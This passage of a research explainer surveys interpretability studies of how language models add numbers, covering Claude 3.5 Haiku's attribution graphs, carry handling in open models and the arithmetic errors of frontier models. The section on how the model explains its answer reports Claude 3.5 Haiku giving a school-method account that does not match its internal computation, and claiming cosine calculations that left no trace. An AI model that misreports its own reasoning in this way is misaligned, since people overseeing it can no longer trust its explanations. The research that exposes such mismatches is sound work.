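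Other parts of the dispute can be tested. If the model rotates circles, its logits should depend almost entirely on the sum of the operands, so 27 + 58, 26 + 59 and 40 + 45 should produce similar scores. If it uses the Pizza algorithm, the logits would also depend in a regular way on the difference between the operands. Independent rules could make the scores depend on the operands in many irregular ways, for example if one problem happens to match more rules than another with the same sum. Random noise in the representation of particular numbers would make these patterns harder to distinguish, so the test would need many pairs for each sum.

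A second experiment would rotate the circles without enlarging them. Rotating the period-10 circle by 36°, the period-5 circle by 72° and the period-2 circle by 180° should raise the last digit by one in every problem. The tens digit should change only when the last digit passes 9. If the rotation worked only for some operands, or only with the circles enlarged to ten times their normal size, the answer would have to depend on something besides the circles.

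Researchers could also keep only the part of each late neuron's output that lies on the circles and discard the rest. If the Clock account is right, the model should still add correctly, at least up to the layers that convert angles into logits. If the discarded parts held the sharp edges of ranges such as 150 to 180, accuracy would fall, and the rules would be contributing something to addition that the circles can't.

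## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers

The Clock experiments began with circles in the number representations, and the work on heuristics began with single neurons. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used a method that assumes neither to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024, adds 36 + 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and uses addition as a test case. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to other behaviour of the same model. The researchers found that the model estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit separately, then combines the two.

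### A model that is easier to read

Because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, each read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises the transcoder for activating many features at once, so each feature tends to respond to something a person can name. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

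Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. It doesn't match the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference back as a fixed correction. They also reuse the attention weights from the original model's run on that prompt. The total input to a feature t is then a plain sum over its sources,

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of source s and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two. Each term is one arrow in an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the question to the answer. The researchers prune the weak parts of the graph and group similar features by hand.

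The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features inside the original and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### From 36 + 59 to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly computes all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. To label the features, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each one's activity at the equals sign for all these sums, with the two operands as axes. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a particular pair of last digits as a regular grid of dots.

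For 36 + 59, the main features form two paths:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | Near 30; near 59 | Ends in 6; ends in 9 |
| Number to add | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Lookup | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Ameisen and colleagues also describe a medium-precision path. The paths meet in a feature for sums ending in 95. Both this feature and those for the sum's rough size support the final answer.

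The lookup features act like entries in a memorised addition table for single digits. They are necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and activates only if the total is high enough. Let f(a, b) be the total when the operands end in a and b. Each operand contributes separately, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If a feature for sums ending in 5 adds a separate input from each digit, its total must be positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same combined value, so at least one of them must be positive too, and the feature would also activate for that pair. Lookup features avoid this problem because each can respond to a single pair of digits, and a later feature can combine their outputs. In the transcoder's weights, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, among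 others.

### The tens digit without a carry

The last-digit path leaves 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195 as possible sums. If the rough path narrows the sum to the range 89 to 98, only 95 remains, because any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5.

In school addition, the 9 in 36 + 59 = 95 comes from 3 + 5 plus a carried 1, and leaving out the carry would give 85. The rough path doesn't need a separate carry, because it treats 36 as a number in the high thirties and 59 as almost 60, and these add up to more than 90. The units digits affect the tens digit of the answer because they contribute to the size of the numbers being added.

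The estimate has to be fairly precise, though. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is halfway between 95 and 105. Using only the tens digits is no better, since a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties can total anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. The lookup feature for "near 36 plus near 60" is more precise than either.

### Suppressing one path at a time

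Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model by reversing the sign of their activations. Suppressing either operand's last-digit features shut down the whole last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the operands' rough size had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the two paths run in parallel.

With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The 98 is also slightly odd because 88 ends in the same digit and is closer to 92, so either the label "near 92" is approximate or other features push the estimate up.

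Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 + 9 spread the model's probability over about five neighbouring answers, as expected if the model still had the rough estimate but not the last digit.

These tests give little evidence about whether there is a carry, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 both produce one. School addition would also put a 9 in the tens place of 39 + 59 and 36 + 56. A more informative test would swap in the lookup feature for a pair without a carry, such as 1 + 2. The answer should be 93 if the tens digit depends only on the rough path, and 83 if it depends on a carry from the units. For now, the case against a carry is that the rough path makes one unnecessary and the researchers' graph doesn't include one.

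### The same features in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 + 9 active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, for example, each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the feature was active where the model had to predict that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a table of business costs that rise by about $9,000 a row, at the point where $26,880 is followed by $35,820.

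The most surprising example was a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token to predict was the year, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model has to add 36 and 59 again. In the graph for this prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found five features from the plain arithmetic problems, combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

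In the citation example, the researchers also suppressed the lookup feature, which had little direct effect on the output but weakened the later sum features enough to change the predicted year. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This is much stronger evidence of reuse than the two tables provide, because for the tables the researchers only observed that the feature was active.

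The model can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. When it completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help turn the 9 into an input for the multiplication. Researchers have not yet explained how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition, or how it identifies which numbers to add.

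The calendar experiments showed similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. When Feucht and colleagues set the 28 addition neurons to zero, the model's accuracy on sentences about what time it will be some hours from now fell from 86% to 48%. Flipping the neurons' signs lowered it to 17%.

### How the model explains its answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95, and they asked how it had got there. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added 3, 5 and 1, which is the method taught in school. The researchers traced how the model had produced 95 in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as when it was given the sum alone. These included features for rough size, which the model's explanation leaves out.

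They think the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations people have written, while training shapes its internal method for adding only through whether its predictions are right. The explanation is therefore what a person would typically write, not a record of the computation.

The mismatch is only partial. The step 6 + 9 = 15 resembles the lookup feature, so the main differences are the carry and the missing estimate. Because the graph is incomplete, a carry could also play some part. Still, the example shows that a correct, plausible explanation is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer, at least when the model gives it afterwards.

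Steps that a model writes before its answer can be more reliable. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its features represented the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one.

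### How much the graph captures

The transcoder fails to reproduce about 22% of the MLPs' output, by a normalised measure of error. The fixed corrections make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they show what information moves between tokens but not why. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the computation. Each graph takes a few hours to interpret.

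Labelling is another source of error. The researchers thought a lookup feature for 6 + 9 responded to any sum ending in 5 until they plotted the features over all 10,000 sums, a complete check that few subjects allow.

The interventions are also a weaker test than they seem. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature will almost certainly weaken the features it feeds directly, because the prediction and the test use the same weights. The effects further along the path and on the answer are the informative results. The researchers also usually tried each intervention at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect.

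### Lookup table or rotating circle?

The lookup features may partly be a product of the transcoder. In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several organisations point out that a transcoder can break up geometric structures in the model it imitates. A smooth circle of numbers could become many separate features, one for each combination of inputs. This may be why the transcoder's features form a table, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix. Each graph also covers only one prompt, while patterns such as the helix emerge from comparing many.

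Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts are largely compatible, and that their features amount to high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. But they also found features for numbers that start with 9 or with 95, which periodic waves don't describe well. They see their result as extending the bag of heuristics into a "graph of heuristics", in which simple rules about the operands feed into more precise rules about the sum.

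Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, suggest that studying neurons may reveal as much as using a transcoder. In transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, they found that most of the features writing to the part of layer 18 that holds the sum match single neurons among the 28 that Feucht and colleagues had identified. Removing these features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had a strong effect. This agreement makes it less likely that the features are artifacts of the transcoder, but Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums and so aren't subject to the constraint that makes lookup features necessary.

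Their preliminary results on cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used for Claude, are less encouraging. In two small open models, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. The researchers suspect that these long connections don't reflect how the original model computes.

### Repeats on other models

Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of features in their 18-layer research model, which got 98.6% of the sums right and had less precise features. Arora and colleagues looked for the same features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by searching for last-digit and tens-digit neurons. Their results support the sum features at the end of both paths, but their search didn't cover lookup features for pairs of digits.

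In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Others have since added support for Qwen3 4B, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, has added Gemma 3. The examples in the August 2025 review include factual questions, ambiguous sentences and rhymes, but no new study of addition. None of this follow-up work traces addition in a Claude model newer than 3.5 Haiku.

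## Carries in multi-digit sums by pretrained language models

Most sums that researchers have traced inside pretrained models have answers that fit in one token. In longer sums, a carry may have to reach a digit in an earlier token.

In both 242 + 357 = 599 and 248 + 357 = 605, the hundreds column sums to 5 and the tens column sums to 9, so only the units decide whether the answer starts with 5 or 6. A model that writes one digit per token and uses only the current column and the next one to the right would have no basis for treating the two sums differently when it writes the first digit.

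### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that pretrained models add in this way. They tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, which write one digit per token, and Llama 3, which writes up to three.

The researchers first trained linear probes on 4,500 sums of two three-digit numbers. When Mistral and the larger Gemma were about to write the hundreds digit, the probes predicted that digit well, the tens digit less well, and the units digit with below 24% accuracy at every layer. The researchers conclude that these models ignore the units at that point.

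Probing for the carry out of the units column would have been a more direct test than probing for the units digit of the answer. To write the hundreds digit, the only information a model needs from the units column is whether it produces a carry. Labels of this kind appear in the small addition models that resolve carries exactly.

The accuracy figures are better evidence. Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 sums for each way the lower columns can affect the hundreds digit, and measured how often the models got that digit right.

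| Case | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens sum to less than 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Tens sum to less than 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Tens sum to 10 or more | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

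Almost all the errors are in the last two rows, where one column of lookahead isn't enough, but there are fewer than we would see from a rule that can't use the units. Such a rule has to treat the two rows alike. If it adds a carry 30% of the time, it gets 30% of the fourth row right and 70% of the fifth, and the two accuracies add up to 100% however often it carries. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B, so all three models must get some information from the units.

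Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 9B does well on the fourth row because it tends to add a carry in uncertain cases. That tendency would have lowered its score on the fifth row, but it also did best of the three models there.

An intervention on Gemma 2 9B shows that the model looks ahead to the next column for a carry. *Modular Arithmetic*, by the same research group, had identified neurons specific to the tens column. The researchers copied the activations of these neurons from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability that the answer starts with 6 rose by 49 percentage points, and the probability of 5 fell by 50. In Llama 3 8B, the same kind of copying had transferred the digit but not the carry. The results probably differ because Gemma hasn't started on the tens digit at this point, so the tens neurons are only useful for supplying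 a carry. The experiment doesn't test whether the model looks ahead more than one column.

The researchers tested Llama on six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, a carry starts in column 1 (the tens) and passes through column 2 into column 3, the last digit of the first token. Llama 3 70B got column 3 right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of sums with a carry directly from column 2, and 48% of sums with a cascading carry like this one. The test had no matching set of sums in which column 2 adds to 9 but receives no carry, so the low score on cascades could also mean that the model simply leaves out doubtful carries.

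### How often one column is not enough

The share of sums on which a one-column rule fails can be derived from a bound on the carry. In a sum of k numbers, the carry into any column is at most k − 1. If this holds for one column, its running sum is at most 9k + (k − 1) = 10k − 1, so the carry into the next column is also at most k − 1.

Suppose the model knows only the sum s of the next column to the right. The carry from that column is ⌊s/10⌋, or one more if the carry into it is large enough. When adding k numbers, the larger carry is possible only if the last digit of s is at least 11 − k, which means 9 for two numbers and 8 or 9 for three. The carry is therefore uncertain for k − 1 of the ten possible last digits.

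With random digits, every last digit of s is equally likely, because the last number in the column shifts the total by 0 to 9 with equal probability. The share of cases in which one column does not settle its outgoing carry is therefore

$$P(\text{undetermined}) = \frac{k-1}{10}$$

or 10% for two numbers and 20% for three. This is an upper limit, because a units column receives no carry and so always settles what it sends.

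Baeumel and colleagues get smaller shares because they weight all possible column sums equally. With two numbers, one sum out of 19 is undetermined, and a coin toss in that case gives 97.4% accuracy on the first digit. But the sums are not equally likely when the digits are random, since ten pairs of digits sum to 9 and only one pair sums to 18. With random digits, the coin toss gives 95% for two numbers and 90% for three, compared with 92.8% for three under their method. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8% on two numbers, above both versions of the supposed limit.

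Such a rule can also do better than a coin toss, because the two possible carries are rarely equally likely. When three numbers are added and the tens sum ends in 9, any carry from the units increases the carry into the hundreds, and the units produce a carry in 78% of cases. If the tens sum ends in 8, only a carry of 2 has this effect, which happens in 12% of cases. A rule that always picks the more likely carry gets 96.6% of hundreds digits right. With ten numbers it still gets about 93%, while the coin toss falls to 55%.

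This weakens the paper's explanation of why models do badly on long lists of numbers. As the number of operands rose from two to ten, first-digit accuracy in Mistral and the Gemma models fell roughly as expected from random guessing between possible carries, and was lower still for the longest lists. Looking ahead only one column doesn't make so steep a fall inevitable. The models either don't favor the likelier carry or make other mistakes, such as adding a column of ten digits incorrectly.

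### A carry with a fractional part

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They studied Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so the model never continued from an error.

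They trained logistic regression probes on the residual stream after the last layer, at the fifth digit of the answer. Each probe had its own dataset, balanced for the quantity it was trained to predict.

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model is about to write | 98.8% |
| Column sum, last digit only | 98.6% |
| Carry-in | 96.8% |
| True digit | 94.9% |
| Whether the model is about to make an error | 82.4% |

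Wen and colleagues then define the carry potential, which counts everything to the right of a column at its proper place value:

$$\varphi_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{s_{k-j}}{10^{j}}$$

In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens column sums to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Dropping the hundreds digits, adding what remains (23 + 92 + 36 = 151) and dividing by 100 gives the same value. Rounding the potential down always gives the exact carry, which is 1 here.

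In their model of the errors, Qwen's estimate of the potential is off by a random amount with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If δ is the fractional part of the potential, the probability of an error is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers missed carries and the second covers carries that should not be there. The best fit was σ ≈ 0.05. At that level, a potential of 1.51 is safe, while one of 1.98 gives the wrong carry about a third of the time.

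Qwen's errors fit this pattern. They cluster where the potential is close to a whole number and are rare halfway between whole numbers. The formula explains 80% of the variation in the error rate. Of the wrong digits in one sample, 93% were off by one. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B gave similar curves, with σ at about 0.05 and 0.07. In Qwen3-4B, σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

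But the fitted noise seems too small to account for all the errors. For random operands, the fractional part of the potential is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and averaging the formula over that range gives an error rate of 0.8σ, or 4% per digit. At that rate, Qwen would get about two thirds of the ten-digit sums right, but it got only 28% right in the tests described below. Either the curve understates the errors near whole numbers or something other than this noise also causes errors.

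### Steering and correcting the last layer

To test whether the carry potential affects the answer, Wen and colleagues took states that share a column sum ending in 3, so the answer digit is 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. They computed the direction from the average carry-1 state to the average carry-2 state and pushed individual states along it. The table shows the four examples they report, with pushes in their units.

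| Carry potential | Digit the model wrote | Correct digit | Push needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 1.96 | 5 | 4 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 4 | 5 | +0.3 |
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |

The two wrong answers, whose potentials are close to 2, needed smaller pushes than the two right ones. This fits the noise model, but the test is weak because it takes place just before the output. A direction from states that produce a 4 to states that produce a 5 will raise the logit of 5 relative to 4, whatever mechanism produced those states. An answer with a narrow margin will also flip with a smaller push, whatever the mechanism. As with patching after the last layer, the test's success doesn't show how the model computed the carry.

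The researchers also used the probes to correct answers. One probe reads the last digit of the column sum and another reads the carry potential. If no carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential could produce the digit the model chose, the method replaces that digit with the one the probes imply. This raised per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of completely correct sums from 28% to 32%.

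Wen and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the model still represents the right information when it outputs the wrong digit. Their breakdown supports this for the column sum but not for the carry. Accuracy reached 96.0% when they gave the method the true carry and used the probe for the column sum, but 90.5% when they gave it the true column sum and used the probe for the carry. The carry a probe recovers from the last layer is therefore often wrong when the answer is wrong. A simpler method, which replaces the model's digit with a probe's guess at the true digit, reached 89.1% in the same test and did better on Qwen3-8B.

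In probes of earlier layers, the column sum and the carry potential both became readable at about layer 24, six layers before the logit lens could pick out the digit. The carry-in was less steadily readable across the middle layers. It became readable in sharper steps in attention outputs than in MLP outputs, which suggests that attention gathers the carry and the MLPs refine it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge they have not located a circuit.

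### A noisy estimate or a short lookahead?

The two accounts predict nearly the same errors for sums of three numbers. Suppose a model reads the next column exactly and replaces everything further right with its average. With three numbers, the carry potential at that next column averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It counts for a tenth as much one column further left, so the model's estimate there has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is the noise level that Wen and colleagues fitted. Their curve therefore can't show whether a model estimates the whole potential imprecisely or reads one column ahead and uses the average for the rest.

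A pair of sums with the same potential would separate the accounts:

| Sum | Tens column | Units column | Carry potential at the hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 + 234 + 145 = 502 | 9 | 12 | 1.02 |
| 127 + 238 + 137 = 502 | 8 | 22 | 1.02 |

With a noisy estimate of the potential, the first digit is equally hard to get right in both sums. A rule that looks at only one column and picks the likelier carry gets the first sum right but starts the second with a 4.

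Existing results on two-number sums support the noisy estimate. When the tens sum to 9, the potential at the hundreds is between 0.90 and 0.99 without a carry from the units and between 1.00 and 1.08 with one. Applying Qwen's noise of 0.05 to the last two rows of Baeumel and colleagues' table predicts accuracies of about 69% with the carry and 76% without it. Gemma 2 2B scored 68% and 75%. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since the noise level comes from another model and longer sums. But Gemma's two accuracies add up to 143%, and a one-column rule can't produce a pair that adds up to more than 100%.

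The noisy estimate also explains why a model can appear to have a lookahead of one. Each column counts for a tenth as much as the one to its left, so noise of 0.05 blurs the second column and almost completely hides the third. But when the model adds four or five numbers, the fitted noise is two to four times what a one-column rule would ignore, so neither explanation fully accounts for the errors.

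In a long cascade, the potential is so close to a whole number that any realistic noise hides the difference, and the model can only guess. The small models that resolve carries exactly don't have this weakness. Wen and colleagues found the clustered errors in one such model before it had finished training. Once training was complete, the states for different digits formed more distinct groups. Noisy rounding may therefore be a stage that models get past with longer training on arithmetic.

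The account does not extend easily to multiplication, where carries are larger. In 99 × 99, the tens column has a running sum of 170 and sends a carry of 17. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) fitted the noise model to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two two-digit numbers, and the fit was worse than a flat line ($R^2 = -1.74$). Wrong digits in the tens column had the same parity as the correct digit 93% of the time, against 44% expected by chance. A carry that is off by one would flip the parity. These errors look more like those of a model that has the right period-2 wave and a poor estimate of the rest. The parity pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, which got only 25% and 29% of the products right. In the two highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one, as in the small multiplication model with the carry ring that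 Satariyan and colleagues studied.

### Carries in written-out working

A model that writes out its working can include the carry in the text. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) asked whether training after pretraining changes how a model handles carries internally or in writing. The study used Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers published a copy after each of three stages of this training. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, the second trains it to produce answers that a judge prefers, and the third rewards answers that a program can verify. The models added two-, four- and six-digit numbers.

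Dalton trained linear probes for carries on the first and last of these copies. At the end of the question, before any working, the probes identified carry-ins with 71% accuracy in the first copy and 74% in the last. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 57%. Two thirds of the way through the working, accuracy fell to 57% and 61%. Dalton trained the probes on at most 192 problems, using activations with 4,096 coordinates, so these scores may understate how much carry information the activations contain.

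Dalton then tried to change the carry in three ways, mostly using pairs of problems where the opposite carry should change exactly one digit of the answer.

- Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions.
- A trained search for the part of the activations that holds the carry selected about half of all the dimensions. Swapping that part between problems gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases in the first copy and 12.5% in the last.
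- Replacing the activations at the eight tokens just before the column's calculation never produced the predicted answer in either copy.

These tests did not isolate a carry variable introduced by the later stages of training, but this does not show that none exists. The model's written working usually states each carry in words, so after an intervention changes the activations at a few tokens, the model can read the carry again from an earlier sentence. The text therefore contains the same kind of redundancy that misled ablation in small models.

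Another experiment supports this reading. Dalton blocked the model's attention to the sentence that adds a carry, which disrupted the calculation barely more than blocking a random sentence. Blocking both that sentence and the previous one, which works out the carry, disrupted the last copy more than blocking a random pair. The damage extended to other digits, and sometimes the model did not finish its answer, so the effect is not limited to carries.

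The written working also affects the result, whichever copy continues from it. On 100 problems, the first copy got 89% right when it continued from its own working and 96% when it continued from the last copy's. The last copy got 91% right from the first copy's working and 95% from its own. Later training therefore seems to have improved the working more than the model's use of it.

Accuracy was lowest, at 66 to 74%, on sums whose digits suggest carries but produce no long chain. It was 97 to 100%, with and without working, on sums in which a carry passes through every column. A model that tends to carry whenever the digits suggest it would show this pattern. Familiarity may also help on the long chains, since 9999 + 1 = 10000 was the only four-digit test problem that appeared in the published data from the three stages.

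### Errors of frontier models

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, looked for the same kinds of mistakes in the strongest commercial models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they gave each model 100 pairs of numbers to add and asked for just the answer. Every model except a version of Gemini that could run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer.

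Two kinds of error account for 92% of the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% from Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% from GPT-5. The first is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted. For 555555 + 123456, for example, it might start its answer with 567900, the first six digits of 5555550 + 123456. Most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of this kind. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, in which case its three-digit tokens leave no shorter token at the end.

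Most of Claude's errors were of the second kind, which the researchers call close carries. The model carries when the running sum in a column is 9, or fails to carry when it is 10. These are the cases in which the carry potential of the next column is within 0.1 of a whole number, so Wen and colleagues' account also predicts errors there. About half of close carries have a column sum of exactly 9. In the others, the sum is 8 with a carry-in or 10 without one, and looking one column ahead is enough to determine the carry. Counting errors separately for these two groups would directly test the lookahead rule on these models, but Bie and colleagues did not report them that way.

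They found that close-carry errors occur almost independently. If a model errs on each close carry with probability $p$, it gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. Roughly a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 100-digit sum has about 20. If $p$ is 1%, the model would get 82% of such sums right. The formula matched the position of the first error well for Gemma 3 27B, but less well for some other models, which were more reliable near the end of the number.

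The models in that study are now more than a year old, and newer ones do far better. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, October 2026) reports a test of 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207, and all their errors were in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The models could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem, enough to write out the working for many of the problems. The scores therefore show that frontier models can now add very long numbers, but not whether they have become better at working out carries before they write.

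Mohsenvand's own system avoids the problem by keeping the carry outside the network. A small Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters takes an image of one column at a time, including the carry, and outputs the digit and the next carry. Addition has only 242 possible images, so checking them all guarantees correct sums of any length, provided the program that moves from column to column is also correct.

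A network can also add exactly without such help. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent edited the weights of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so that they could add. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but the edited models made no errors on test sums of up to 30 digits. Before the edits, the larger model became less accurate as the numbers grew, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice material did not prevent this. The architecture is therefore probably not what limits these models on long carries.
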